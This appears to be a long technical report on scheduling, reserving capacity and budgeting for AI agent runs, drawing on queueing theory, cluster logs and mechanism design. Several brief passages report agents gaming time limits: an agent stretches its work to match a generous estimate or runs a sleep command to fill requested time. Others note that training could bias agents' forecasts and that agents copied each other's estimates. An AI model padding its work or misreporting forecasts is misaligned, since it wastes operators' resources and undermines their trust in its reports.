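In a real queue, new jobs arrive while others wait, and the order in which jobs run matters more when the machine is busy. Mitzenmacher (2019), in *Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction*, derived formulas for such queues. In his main example, jobs arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution. Each job's estimate is drawn from an exponential distribution whose mean is the job's true length.

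Such an estimate has a typical miss of about 2.8, or about 2.7 with the bias divided out. That is close to the scatter of the agents in *AgentTime*. Here are the average times from arrival to completion, in multiples of the average job length, when jobs run without interruption:

| Share of time the machine is busy | Order of arrival | Shortest estimate first | Shortest job first, exact lengths |
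|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| 99% | 100.0 | 29.1 | 18.5 |

At 90 percent load, these poor estimates provide 80 percent of the improvement that exact lengths would. At 50 percent load there is little to gain, and an operator could just as well run jobs in order of arrival. Mitzenmacher defines the "price of misprediction" as the ratio of the result with predictions to the result with exact information. In this example, it is 4/3 for a large batch that arrives all at once, compared with 2 for a scheduler without estimates.

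This is encouraging for agents' time forecasts, but agent jobs probably vary more in length than an exponential distribution implies. That makes them easier to rank, but it also lengthens the delay when a very long job runs ahead of shorter ones.

A scheduler that can interrupt jobs should do even better, since it can always work on the job with the least time remaining. This rule is the best possible when job lengths are exact, but Scully, Grosof and Mitzenmacher (2021) showed in *Uniform Bounds for Scheduling with Job Size Estimates* that it can fail badly with estimates. Suppose a 60-minute job is estimated at 10 minutes. After 10 minutes its estimated remaining time is zero, so it has top priority and no new job can displace it for the next 50 minutes. If jobs can be underestimated at all, the average wait under this rule can be arbitrarily many times the shortest possible average.

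The simplest fix gives each job a fixed priority based on its original estimate. The job above would keep its priority of 10 minutes, and a new 5-minute job could interrupt it at any time. If every estimate lies between β and α times the true length, the average time to completion under this rule is at most α/β times what it would be with exact lengths. Scully and colleagues also designed a rule in which the priority counts down to zero and then rises back to the original estimate. Its guarantee for bad estimates is weaker, but its performance approaches the best possible as the estimates become exact.

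Underestimates are therefore more dangerous than overestimates for a scheduler that subtracts the tokens used from a forecast. All eight models tested by Bai and colleagues underestimated their token use, so the count would often reach zero with most of the run still to come. Making every forecast too low by the same factor, such as three, can also change the order in which this scheduler ranks jobs, though it would not change the order under shortest-job-first.

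### How much to reserve

For a reservation, the size of the estimate matters and the order doesn't. If an operator reserves q minutes and the run takes longer, each missing minute costs c_u, perhaps because the operator has to rent extra capacity at a high price. If the run is shorter, each idle minute costs c_o. One more reserved minute saves c_u if the run needs it and wastes c_o if not. The operator should add minutes until the two balance:

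c_u × P(run longer than q) = c_o × P(run no longer than q).

Solving for the probability on the right gives

P(run no longer than q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

If each minute the reservation falls short costs nine times as much as each idle minute, the operator should reserve the 90th percentile of the run's likely length. If the two costs are equal, the median is best.

The ten past runs in the earlier example of correcting a forecast show how much this matters. Their ratios of actual time to forecast turn a new forecast of 20 minutes into ten equally likely run lengths: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 14, 24 and 50 minutes. With $9 for a missing minute and $1 for an idle one, the average costs are:

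| Minutes reserved | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 6.5 (the median) | $66.50 |
| 12.5 (the mean) | $50.50 |
| 20 (the agent's forecast) | $41.50 |
| 24 to 50 | $37.50 |
| 100 | $87.50 |

The agent's forecast was too high for eight of the ten runs. The median predicts run time better, but the forecast makes a better reservation. This is luck, because the agent's bias is unrelated to the operator's costs. Any reservation from 24 to 50 minutes has the same cost here because exactly nine of the ten runs fit within 24 minutes. The upper end of that range is safer, since a future run may take longer than any of these ten.

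Reserving capacity separately for each job is wasteful if the operator can pool it, because long and short runs mostly cancel out in the total. For 100 such jobs with independent lengths, about 1,430 machine-minutes would be enough nine times in ten. That is 14.3 machine-minutes per job, compared with 24 to 50 for separate reservations.

The rule also assumes that the loss from a shortfall grows with its length. But if the run has to stop when its time is up, the operator loses the whole run, however close it was to finishing. Another minute is then worth allowing as long as the chance of finishing in that minute, times the value of the finished job, exceeds the cost of the minute.

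Memory on a model server poses the same problem. The server keeps the processed text in memory while a model writes a response, so memory use grows with every token. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, Ye and Zhou, 2025) compares two ways of planning for responses whose length is known only to lie within a range. The first reserves enough memory for the longest length in the range, so memory never runs out but fewer responses fit at a time. The second starts with the shortest length, raises the estimate as the response grows, and cancels and restarts some responses if memory runs short.

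The second method, which starts low, is far better when the range is wide. If the top of the range is four times the bottom, the cautious method's worst-case total time is proven to be between 6 and 10 times that of a scheduler that knows the true lengths. The second method's limit grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between top and bottom. In simulations on recorded conversations, the cautious method did well only when the ranges were narrow, while the second method came close to the scheduler that knows the true lengths.

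This is consistent with the 9-to-1 example. Reserving too little memory does little harm if the server can restart a response, so the best reservation is low. But Chen and colleagues assume that a restarted response has the same length as before. A restarted agent might take a different path, and the operator would have to pay again for all the work the agent had already done, including any changes to files. Operators should therefore reserve more for agents than this result suggests, unless the harness can save a run and resume it.

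### Tests on model servers

The same prompt can produce responses of very different lengths, because the model picks each token partly at random. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) measured this by generating 100 responses to each of 1,000 real prompts. For a typical prompt, one response in ten was longer than about 4.6 times the median length, and one in a hundred was longer than about 11 times the median. Distributions like this, in which extreme values are fairly common, are called heavy-tailed.

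The paper's scheduling rule, Tail Inflated Expectation (TIE), takes this into account. A small language model reads each prompt and predicts a whole distribution of response lengths. The scheduler then calculates

score = average length + b × average length of the longest tenth

and runs the request with the lowest score first. The weight b rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue grows, since a long response does more harm when more requests are waiting behind it. If two requests both average 500 tokens but the longest tenth averages 1,000 for one and 3,000 for the other, their scores at b = 0.5 are 1,000 and 2,000, so the more predictable request goes first. Scores also fall the longer a request waits, so that long requests eventually get their turn.

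At 100 requests per second on a model with 8 billion parameters, TIE reduced average latency per output token by a factor of 4.73 compared with serving requests in order of arrival, and by a factor of 2.31 compared with the best earlier method, which learns to rank requests by length. Most of the improvement over that method came from predicting a distribution. Ranking by its mean alone gave 0.75 seconds per token, and adding the tail term lowered this to 0.67. The shape of the distribution mattered more than the tail term. With a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, latency was 1.63 seconds, about the same as with the earlier method.

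The server was heavily overloaded in this test. Requests still waited an average of 48 seconds for their first token under TIE, compared with 128 seconds when the server handled them in order of arrival. Measuring latency per token also makes rules that favour short responses look better, because the same wait adds more latency per token when the response is short. On a model with 70 billion parameters, TIE's latency per token was 1.8 times lower than the best earlier method's, but the wait for the first token fell by only 19 percent.

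An operator who buys model access from a vendor can't reorder requests inside the vendor's servers, but can decide when to send each one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, simulated this with a mock provider that slows down under load. They kept the scheduler the same and varied what it knew about each request. The following table shows how long the slowest twentieth of short requests took, at minimum, under high load with a balanced mix of requests:

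| What the scheduler knew | Time |
|---|---|
| Nothing about size | 2,067 ms |
| Size class only (short, medium, long or very long) | 415 ms |
| Rough size estimate for each request | 355 ms |
| Exact size | 346 ms |

Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that class labels are enough for useful scheduling, although they conclude that it requires an estimate for each request. The labels alone provided 96 percent of the improvement from no information to rough estimates. In the same test, the scheduler with labels also completed more requests per second within their deadlines, 5.7 compared with 3.9.

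The labels were always correct, though, and labels based on an agent's forecast wouldn't be. A formula by Mitzenmacher shows how much that might matter. Suppose there are only short and long jobs, and the long ones take r times as long. If the scheduler mislabels a share p of the short jobs and a share q of the long ones, the average wait is at most

1 + (p + q)(√r − 1)/2

times the wait with correct labels. With long jobs 16 times as long and one job in ten mislabelled each way, this is 1.3. With random labels it is 2.5. Sorting agents' jobs into a few wide classes therefore seems a sensible choice when the forecasts are rough.

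Serving short requests first can delay long ones. Another simulation by Yuan and colleagues measured the time within which 90 percent of requests finished. Compared with serving requests in order of arrival, putting short ones first made short requests 27 percent faster but long requests 116 percent slower. Alternating between short and long requests made short ones 32 percent faster and long ones only 17 percent slower.

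### From responses to whole agent runs

A scheduler that ranks agents by the length of their next response can run them in the wrong order. Suppose one agent needs 40 more calls of 10 seconds each, and another needs 2 more calls of 30 seconds each. The scheduler puts the first agent ahead at every call, so if tool waits are negligible, the runs finish after 400 and 460 seconds. Ranking by the time left in each run would put the second agent first. The runs would then finish after 60 and 460 seconds, cutting the mean completion time from 430 seconds to 260.

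To do this, the server has to track which requests belong to the same run and how much of the run remains. Some systems get this information from the program that makes the calls. Ouyang and colleagues list Parrot and SGLang among the tools that give the server a program's structure or the dependencies between its steps. For structured workflows, predictors such as Pythia and Chimera can estimate the remaining work. An open-ended agent has no such structure, because its next call depends on what its tools return.

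TIE's predictor doesn't transfer well to such runs. When Ouyang and colleagues adapted it to predict the tokens remaining in GPT-5.4's bug-fixing runs, its average error was 119,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for TokenCast. Training TIE itself on agent runs would be expensive. Its training used 20 responses to each of 45,000 prompts, and the same number of agent runs would cost $13.5 million at *AgentTime*'s $15 per run.

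TokenCast looks more promising as the basis for a scheduler because it updates its forecast after every call. When a run passes its original forecast, the scheduler gets a new estimate of what remains instead of one stuck at zero. But the replay by Ouyang and colleagues tested when to stop runs over budget, not how to order a queue, so it doesn't show how much waiting time TokenCast would save. TIE's gains aren't a reliable guide to that either, because agent runs also spend time on tools, such as test suites, that a faster model server doesn't speed up.

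An operator could measure the savings from a log of past runs without running any agents. Using the logged arrival times, forecasts and actual lengths, the operator would simulate the queue with runs ordered by arrival, by forecast, by class median and by actual length. The simulation would be valid only if the runs would have taken just as long under the new rule.

### Estimates that depend on the scheduler

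Mitzenmacher's formulas assume that each job's length and estimate are drawn as a pair from a fixed distribution, independently of every other job. Scully and colleagues assume this too. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) points out that nobody in such a model chooses a prediction to cause trouble. The tests of TIE likewise used requests whose lengths didn't depend on the scheduling rule.

Agents may violate the assumption that errors are independent, because one model often makes all the forecasts and one provider often serves all the runs. If the provider slows down and every run takes twice as long, the order of the queue is still right, but all the reservations fall short at once and the saving from pooling 100 jobs disappears.

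Users may also distort the estimates to suit the scheduling rule. In the three-job example, a user who gets the agent to report half a minute for the 10-minute job has it finished after 10 minutes instead of 13, but delays each of the other two jobs by 10 minutes. Under the half-and-half split, the same lie still delays the other two jobs but gains the user nothing, because the long job finishes after 13 minutes either way. If many users understated their long jobs, errors would be largest where they do the most damage, and the reassuring figures for random errors would no longer apply.

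The worst-case results are safer here. The guarantees by Kumar and colleagues and by Benomar and Perchet hold for any estimates, including dishonest ones, and Ayalon and Cohen's limit holds for any estimates within the stated error. But these results limit only the total delay, not any one user's share of it.

The guarantees also assume that each job has a fixed true length, which may not hold for an agent's run. If an agent like GPT-6 Astra sees an estimate of 30 minutes for a 10-minute job and stretches its work to match, the guarantee still holds, because it compares the schedule with the best one for a 30-minute job. But the operator has lost 20 minutes of machine time, and reordering the jobs can't recover it.

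## Records of shared clusters and deployed agents

Since the 1990s, people who submit jobs to scientific clusters have had to state how long each job will run, and the clusters' logs record how long it took. One log from a 430-node IBM machine at Cornell covers about 79,000 jobs between June 1996 and May 1997. Records of deployed agents are much more limited, so the cluster logs are still the best evidence on what happens to estimates when a scheduler acts on them.

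### Backfilling, and why the estimate is also a limit

Cluster jobs often need several machines at once. If the scheduler starts jobs strictly in order of arrival, free machines sit idle whenever the next job needs more than are available. Backfilling runs smaller jobs from further down the queue on those idle machines.

Suppose a cluster has four machines. Job A is running on three of them, and its user asked for 60 minutes. Job B is next in line and needs all four. Jobs C and D are waiting behind it. Job C needs one machine for 50 minutes, and job D needs one machine for 90 minutes.

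1. The scheduler looks up when A must end and reserves all four machines for B at minute 60.
2. It goes down the queue, looking for jobs that can use the idle machine until then.
3. C will finish by minute 50, so it starts at once.
4. D would still be running at minute 60 and would delay B, so it waits.

*Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2* (Mu'alem and Feitelson, 2001) compared two versions of this rule. Under the EASY scheduler, a small job can move ahead as long as it doesn't delay the first job in the queue. Conservative backfilling doesn't let it delay any waiting job, so it has fewer chances to move ahead.

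If C were still running at minute 60, B couldn't start, so the scheduler kills any job that reaches its requested time. The user's single number is therefore both an estimate and a cap. This was meant to keep requests accurate, since a long request makes backfilling less likely and one that is too short gets the job killed. But the two risks are very unequal. If C's user expects the job to take 30 minutes but thinks it might take 50, a 50-minute request fits the gap just as well as a 30-minute one, and the shorter request risks losing the whole run.

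### How much of the requested time people use

Logs from several clusters, including IBM SP2 machines in San Diego, Cornell and Stockholm, show much the same pattern. Some jobs used almost none of their requested time. Most of these lasted under 90 seconds and probably crashed on starting. Others used exactly 100 percent because the scheduler killed them at the limit. The jobs that ran successfully were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 100 percent of their requested time.

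An even spread means that successful jobs used half of their requested time on average. On the measures used above for agents, it implies a bias and a typical miss of 2.7 each. GPT-5.6 Sol's time forecasts had a bias of about 3 and a typical miss of 3.8, so people's requests are about as inflated as Sol's forecasts but less scattered. People's requests look somewhat more accurate here than they are, because the comparison leaves out jobs that crashed or hit the limit.

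People also request very few different run times, with about 20 values accounting for 90 percent of jobs. If a five-minute job and a 55-minute job are both submitted with a one-hour request, the scheduler can't use the requests to identify which one would fit a ten-minute gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same fault when it forecast an hour and a half for nearly every programming job.

However, a user may have good reason to request twice the time a job ends up using. If the cluster kills jobs that exceed their requested time, the user has to plan for the longest plausible run rather than the typical one. Suppose a job's running time is lognormal, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2. A user who knows this has to request 3.1 times the median running time for a 95 percent chance of finishing, and the job will use only about 40 percent of the requested time on average. We can measure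 the size and direction of errors under real rules from the logs, but we can't tell whether a user was careful, ignorant or trying to manipulate the queue.

To learn more about motive, Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) asked users for another estimate, with no threat of killing the job and a reward for accuracy. About half the users improved their estimates, but the average accuracy hardly changed.

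If users had known the running times and padded them only out of fear, accuracy should have risen sharply. It did not, so ignorance probably explains much of the error. But the users had already given a padded number and may have started from it, and the reward may not have justified the effort of working out a better one. The threat was also removed at the same time as the reward was added, so we can't tell which change helped the users who improved.

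This test would be easier with agents. An operator could ask for the same estimate in two fresh sessions, mentioning a cap in only one, so the agent would have no earlier answer to remember. If the estimates differ, the agent is responding to the cap.

### Why doubling the estimates can shorten the wait

In many simulations, making estimates less accurate improved a cluster's average performance or did no harm. Some researchers proposed that schedulers double every user's estimate before using it. The four-machine cluster shows how this could help. Suppose job B takes 60 minutes and four short jobs take the place of job D. Each short job needs one machine, and one lasts 30 minutes while the other three last 20 minutes each.

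With exact estimates, C finishes at minute 50. Only ten minutes remain before B's reservation, so none of the short jobs fit. B runs from minute 60 to minute 120, and the short jobs run after it.

With doubled estimates, A is listed as ending at minute 120, and the scheduler reserves the machines for B then. When C finishes at minute 50, 70 minutes remain before B's reservation, so the 30-minute job, now listed as 60, can start. A actually ends at minute 60, but the 30-minute job still occupies one machine and is listed as running until minute 110. The scheduler therefore starts the three 20-minute jobs, listed as 40, on the other machines. All four short jobs finish at minute 80, and B starts.

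| Finishing time | Exact estimates | Doubled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Job B | 120 min | 140 min |
| 30-minute job | 150 min | 80 min |
| Each 20-minute job | 140 min | 80 min |
| Mean of the five | 138 min | 92 min |

Doubling the estimates helps because it lets short jobs go first, but this delays the large job at the head of the queue. If more short jobs kept arriving, B could start as late as minute 120. If a scheduler backfills the shortest jobs first, it can get a similar improvement without distorting the estimates.

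The simulations also don't show that users' padding is harmless. They typically multiplied each job's true running time by some factor, so the inflated estimates still carried much more information about which jobs were short than real users' round numbers do.

### Taking the estimate away from the user

EASY++, a scheduler published in 2007, uses a user's runtime estimate only as the limit at which it kills the job. It plans the schedule using the average runtime of the same user's last two jobs as its prediction. If a job outlasts its prediction, the scheduler corrects the prediction and lets the job continue up to the user's limit. A user can request four hours to be safe and still have the job backfilled into a 30-minute gap if their last two jobs averaged under 30 minutes.

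EASY++ made better predictions than EASY and performed better. Its designers were surprised to find that using recent jobs mattered more than searching the history for similar ones. This is probably because people tend to submit similar jobs several times in a row. An agent's user may ask for a bug fix and then a market report, so the last two runs may be a worse guide to the next one. An operator with a log can easily compare predictions from the last two runs with the median for each kind of job.

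Google's Autopilot, which the company's engineers described in 2020, sets a job's memory and processor limits from its past use and adjusts them as the job runs. Jobs with manual limits left 46 percent of their allocation unused, compared with 23 percent under Autopilot. Autopilot also reduced tenfold the number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory.

Jobs with memory limits set by people wasted more memory than Autopilot's jobs and also ran out more often, which suggests that people didn't know what their jobs needed. If they had only been more cautious than Autopilot, their jobs would have run out less often. The jobs in the two groups weren't the same, though, and Autopilot could change a limit later, while most people set one and left it. Autopilot also benefits from services that run for weeks and build up a steady record. A twenty-minute agent run would end before Autopilot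 had collected much data on it.

### Padding in a national system

*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a British study of how to share computing across the country's research clusters, treats padded time requests as a permanent feature to plan for. It describes a requested running time as insurance that the user chooses. A longer request makes the scheduler less likely to kill the job, but usually means a longer wait and may bring a penalty.

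Suppose a finished job is worth $100 to its user and each hour of waiting costs $1. Raising the requested time from four hours to eight lowers the chance that the job runs out of time from 10 percent to 1 percent, but adds two hours of waiting. The longer request gains $9 on average and costs $2, so a sensible user pads the request even without wanting to mislead anyone. Other users make the same calculation, so the requests in the scheduler's queue are a poor guide to how long jobs will run.

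*FAIR-Compute* has little direct evidence on padding. Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed seven organizations that run or fund research computing, but their survey had only ten respondents, mostly people who support users rather than users themselves. No British operator could release job logs on workable terms during the project, so they used logs from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in the United States. Anvil was only about a quarter full, and average waits were between 2 and 5 minutes under every scheduling rule they tried, so bad estimates would have done its users little harm.

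To study a busier cluster, they generated artificial workloads. In the experiment on strategic reporting, they shortened the running times of 20 percent of the jobs, which reduced the average wait from 222 minutes to 195 and changed the waits of jobs they hadn't shortened. When they kept the original order of the queue, the average fell further, to 173 minutes. The experiment shows that one user's job affects everyone else's wait, but it doesn't measure how much harm padding does, because shortening a job frees machine time and a false estimate doesn't.

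Zachariadis and colleagues also argue that charging for reserved capacity rewards overestimates. This seems only partly right. Setting too long a time limit adds no charge if the job releases its machines and billing stops when it finishes. But a user who reserves twice as many processors as the job needs pays for the idle ones for as long as the job runs.

One recommendation is to compare what users requested with what they consumed and let the record affect future priority, with a grace period for newcomers. Some facilities already do something similar. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, reviews projects that use less than 50 percent of a small allocation or less than 80 percent of a large one. Unused credits expire every quarter. These rules discourage hoarding, but they also give users a reason to run work they don't need. Agents would make that especially easy, since GPT-6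 Astra sometimes runs a sleep command to fill the time a user has asked for.

A log of waits and running times also leaves out what the jobs were worth. In another simulation, Zachariadis and colleagues gave 500 jobs deadlines and values. Running them in order of arrival gave an average wait of 557 minutes, and 341 finished on time. A schedule made with full knowledge of the jobs had an average wait of 1,055 minutes, but all 500 finished on time. An operator who judged the two by average wait would pick the one that finished fewer jobs on time.

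### Pauses and copied estimates in AI Village

In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used records from AI Village, a project in which leading models have worked together on computer tasks since April 2025. The agents tracked how long they had worked very accurately when they could see timestamps. They did much worse on 6,070 logged pauses, during which an agent had chosen to stay idle. The researchers report that the gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled, as a geometric mean. This could mean that estimates were typically off by a factor of more than 2, or that the error was more than twice as large as usual. The researchers don't say whether the estimates were too high or too low.

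The length of a pause is probably especially hard for agents to judge. In the recall experiments, transcript length seemed to help agents that had no clock, but a transcript barely grows while an agent waits. An operator who wants an agent to resume after ten minutes should therefore have the harness wake it.

The agents also copied each other's estimates. When an agent had seen another's estimate, its own typically differed by 2 minutes or less, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where it hadn't seen one. In one exchange, an agent said it had worked for more than 80 minutes when the true time was 74. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

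That error was small, and copying is sensible if the first agent has read a clock. But an operator might mistake agreement between agents for independent confirmation. If four agents make independent errors of the same size, averaging their estimates halves the typical error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the typical error by only 4 percent. Operators who want several estimates should collect them in separate sessions, although agents built on the same model may still make the same mistakes.

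### Company budgets and list prices

*Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*, a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times, reports that only 11 percent of nearly 400 businesses could forecast their AI spending accurately. It also reports that lower-priced models cost more than higher-priced ones in 32 percent of cases. These figures suggest that AI costs are hard to predict, but neither measures agents' own estimates.

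The 11 percent comes from *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026), a survey of 396 organizations conducted in April and May by Mavvrik, a company that sells software for controlling AI costs. The survey counts a forecast as accurate if it was within 10 percent of actual spending, so the other 89 percent include companies that missed by 11 percent. An error that small would be an excellent result for an agent forecasting a single run.

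The forecasts cover all AI spending, including coding tools, data storage and companies' own hardware. Charges for data platforms were the most common surprise. Fifteen percent of the organizations that run agents can't attribute the agents' costs at any level, so some respondents also have a poor idea of what they spent.

Random differences between runs can't explain much of a large overrun in an annual budget. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation as large as its mean, and runs are independent, the total for 10,000 runs will typically be within about 1 percent of the expected total. A company that exceeds its annual budget by 30 percent has probably misjudged how much its staff would use AI, chosen a different model, or relied on estimates that were consistently too low. Better forecasts of individual runs would help only with the last of these.

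Mavvrik also reports a decline from 15 percent in 2025. If both surveys were the same size and nothing had changed, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in eleven. According to CFO Dive, 56 percent of companies in the earlier survey missed by 11 to 25 percent and 24 percent missed by more than 50 percent. Since 15 percent were accurate, only 5 percent are left for misses between 25 and 50 percent. That dip is implausible, which makes the detailed figures hard to trust.

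Most of the misses were probably underestimates. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, published in July 2026, 93 percent of respondents said they had exceeded their AI budgets, though McKinsey has an interest in selling advice on the problem. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months. The executive in the title had set his account to buy another $1,000 of tokens whenever it ran out, and a cap would have prevented the charge.

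The 32 percent figure comes from *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the total costs of two models at a time on a whole benchmark. Eight models form 28 pairs, so 12 benchmarks give 336 comparisons. In about 107 of them, the model with the lower list price cost more. The news story's mention of more than 6,800 tasks makes the figure sound like a share of tasks rather than of these comparisons.

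The first version of the paper, from March, found a lower rate of reversals on nine benchmarks, 55 in 252 comparisons (22 percent). The May version added three benchmarks and included agent tasks. If the rate on the original nine had stayed the same, more than 60 percent of comparisons on the new ones would have been reversals, so the model with the higher list price would usually have cost less. But at least one model also changed between the versions, so the agent tasks may not account for the whole increase.

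In the March version, Chen and colleagues attribute the reversals mainly to the amount of reasoning text that models generate before they answer. Across all nine benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million reasoning tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million. Flash's list price was 78 percent lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost $643 to run, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. When the researchers set the price of reasoning tokens to zero, 70 percent of the reversals disappeared. In the May version, they also blame the number of steps that models take in agent tasks, which can differ tenfold.

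The comparisons don't account for whether the answers were right. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. A model that costs half as much per attempt is not better value if it fails three times as often. The model that costs more on a task can also be the one that fails. On one task in the news story, Gemini 3 Flash took nearly 1,000 steps, cost $14 and failed, while the higher-priced Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85 steps for $1.

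An operator choosing between models should therefore run both on a sample of real jobs and divide each model's total bill by its number of successes. Several runs of each job are better than one, because Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning tokens for a single question could vary by a factor of up to 9.7 between runs of the same model.

### From people's estimates to agents'

The most useful lesson from the clusters is to keep the forecast of a job's runtime separate from the limit on it. An operator can ask an agent only how long the job will probably take, and set the limit from past runs. The scheduler can then plan with a realistic forecast without stopping every job that takes longer than usual.

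The agents in *AgentTime* overestimated their time even though nothing was at stake. Users who have to submit a time request for an agent's run may add their own margin to a forecast that is already too high. The operator should log both the agent's forecast and the user's request, because a correction based on the request alone would mix up the agent's error with the user's margin.

Users may also replace the agent's forecast with their own guess. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people how long short tasks would take and had 836 others do them. The predictions were accurate on average for working alone but almost a minute too low for working with a chatbot. The chatbot responded in about three seconds, so most of the missing time went to writing prompts and reading answers. The result is weak evidence of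 how well people would forecast a long agent run, but it suggests that they would leave out the time they need to brief the agent and check its work.

Agents' records are harder to use than cluster records because an agent may adjust its pace to a limit it can see. A physics simulation generally takes equally long whether its user asked for one hour or ten, so a researcher can replay an old log under a new scheduling rule and trust the running times. Before relying on an agent's log in the same way, an operator should run some of the same jobs with different limits to see whether the running times change.

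## Theory of incentives: when overstating or understating pays

Cluster logs can't show whether users pad their requests out of caution or to gain an advantage. Economists instead start with a rule for sharing capacity, assume that everyone reports whatever serves them best, and work out what those reports would be. Their papers call those who make the reports "agents", but they are called "participants" here to avoid confusion with AI agents.

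### Who gains from a false estimate

Users often have a motive to change an AI agent's forecast, and they can do so easily. They can edit the number before submitting the job, ask the agent again until it gives a convenient number, or tell it that the job must take under ten minutes.

A vendor paid per token earns more from longer runs. If the operator approves only cheap plans but then pays for whatever a run uses, the vendor gains most by forecasting low to win approval and then running long. If the forecast instead sets a fixed price, the vendor gains most by forecasting high and keeping the run short, although competition from other vendors may keep the quote down.

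An agent has no stake in its estimates unless training gave it one. Training that rewarded finishing within the forecast would favour high forecasts, and training that rewarded getting plans approved would favour low ones. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever answers tended to come before a reward.

The direction of the gain depends on the rule:

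| Rule | Report that pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest estimate runs first | Too low | The job starts sooner |
| A run stops when it reaches its estimate | Too high | The job is less likely to lose its work |
| Capacity in proportion to estimates | Too high | The job gets a larger share |
| Bonus for finishing below the estimate | Too high | The estimate is easier to beat |
| Approval only for cheap plans | Too low | The plan passes |
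| Vendor receives its estimate as a fixed price | Too high | The vendor keeps the difference |
| Charge for reserved capacity, with free overruns | Too low | The bill is smaller |
| Reward for accuracy alone | Any time the run can fill | The agent can stretch its work to match |

Sharing in proportion to requests is probably the worst of these rules. Suppose two users each need 50 of 100 machines. If one asks for 150 and the other for 50, they get 75 and 25. The second user then has to ask for 150 as well to get 50 machines. Requests can keep rising until the operator can no longer infer need from them.

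Users can also gain without misstating any job's length, by splitting a long job into several short ones and submitting them under different names (Feige and Tennenholtz, *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs*, 2011). In a queue that runs short jobs first, the pieces go ahead of other people's medium-sized jobs. Splitting work among ten agents takes little effort, so an operator should rank a user's jobs by their combined length.

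### Opposite incentives that cancel out

Feige and Tennenholtz combined two rules from the table that encourage opposite misreports, and their scheme uses no payments. Each owner reports a job's length, the machine runs the shortest jobs first until a common deadline, and each job stops at its reported time. An owner who understates the length loses the job's work, while one who overstates it only waits longer. If owners know their jobs' exact lengths, each does best by reporting honestly, and the largest possible number of jobs finishes.

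The rule can fail badly when owners are unsure how long their jobs will take. Suppose a machine is free for ten hours and ten owners have one-hour jobs. Eight others have jobs that usually take six hours but have a 5 percent chance of finishing within half an hour. If everyone reports the usual length, the ten short jobs finish and the long ones never start. The owners of the long jobs therefore have nothing to lose by reporting half an hour. If they all do, their jobs go first and take up four hours, which leaves time for only six short jobs. An average of 0.4 long jobs also finish, so the expected number of finished jobs falls from 10 to 6.4.

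Feige and Tennenholtz proved that no scheduling rule without payments can guarantee finishing a fixed fraction of the jobs that could have finished, even if every job has only two possible lengths and the longer is at most twice the shorter. The forecasts in *AgentTime* typically missed by more than a factor of two, so operators shouldn't expect a queueing rule alone to produce both honest reports and an efficient schedule.

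### Charging the critical value

Payments help, provided that they don't depend on the participant's own claims in the wrong way. Suppose a machine is free for four hours and three users want it:

| Job | Length | Value to its owner | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 hours | $20 | $10 |
| Y | 2 hours | $12 | $6 |
| Z | 2 hours | $8 | $4 |

The operator considers jobs in order of reported value per hour, highest first, and accepts each one that still fits, so X and Y run. This rule is monotone, meaning a higher reported value or a shorter reported length never gets an accepted job rejected. The owner of each accepted job pays its critical value, the lowest value they could have reported and still had it accepted. The owners of X and Y each pay $8, because if either had reported less, Z would have taken that job's place.

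The owner of X can't gain by exaggerating or understating its value. Claiming $30 leaves the payment at $8, and claiming $7 loses the place. False lengths don't help either, as long as the machine stops a job at its reported length:

| Length reported for X | Result | Payment | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Stops halfway | $4 | −$4 |
| 2 hours | Finishes | $8 | $12 |
| 3 hours | Finishes | $18 | $2 |
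| 4 hours | Rejected | $0 | $0 |

Padding the estimate for X by one hour costs its owner $10. With three hours set aside for X, neither of the other jobs fits, so to be accepted X has to outrank Y, whose owner offers $6 per hour. If owners of accepted jobs instead paid whatever they claimed the jobs were worth, the owner of X would claim slightly over $8 instead of $20, and the operator couldn't tell which jobs mattered most.

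In the model used in *Truthful Online Scheduling with Commitments* (2015), where users can overstate a job's length but not understate it, payments can make a scheduling rule truthful if and only if the rule is monotone. Many sensible-looking policies would not be. For example, if an operator sends every job forecast at under five minutes to the back of the queue because such forecasts are usually mistakes, a user with a three-minute job has a reason to claim it will take six.

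### When the party doing the work reports the time

An operator might instead ask several vendors how long each job would take them, and assign the jobs based on their answers. Each vendor has private information about its own speed. Nisan and Ronen studied this problem in a 2001 paper, where each machine's owner bears the cost of the time the machine spends working.

A simple truthful rule gives each job to the machine with the shortest reported time and pays its owner for the second-shortest. Reporting a longer time can't raise the owner's payment and may lose them the job. More generally, a rule can pay the owner for the longest time they could have reported and still won the job, as in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (2026). *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) proves a more complex rule truthful in the same way, by checking that reporting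 a shorter time never loses a machine a job.

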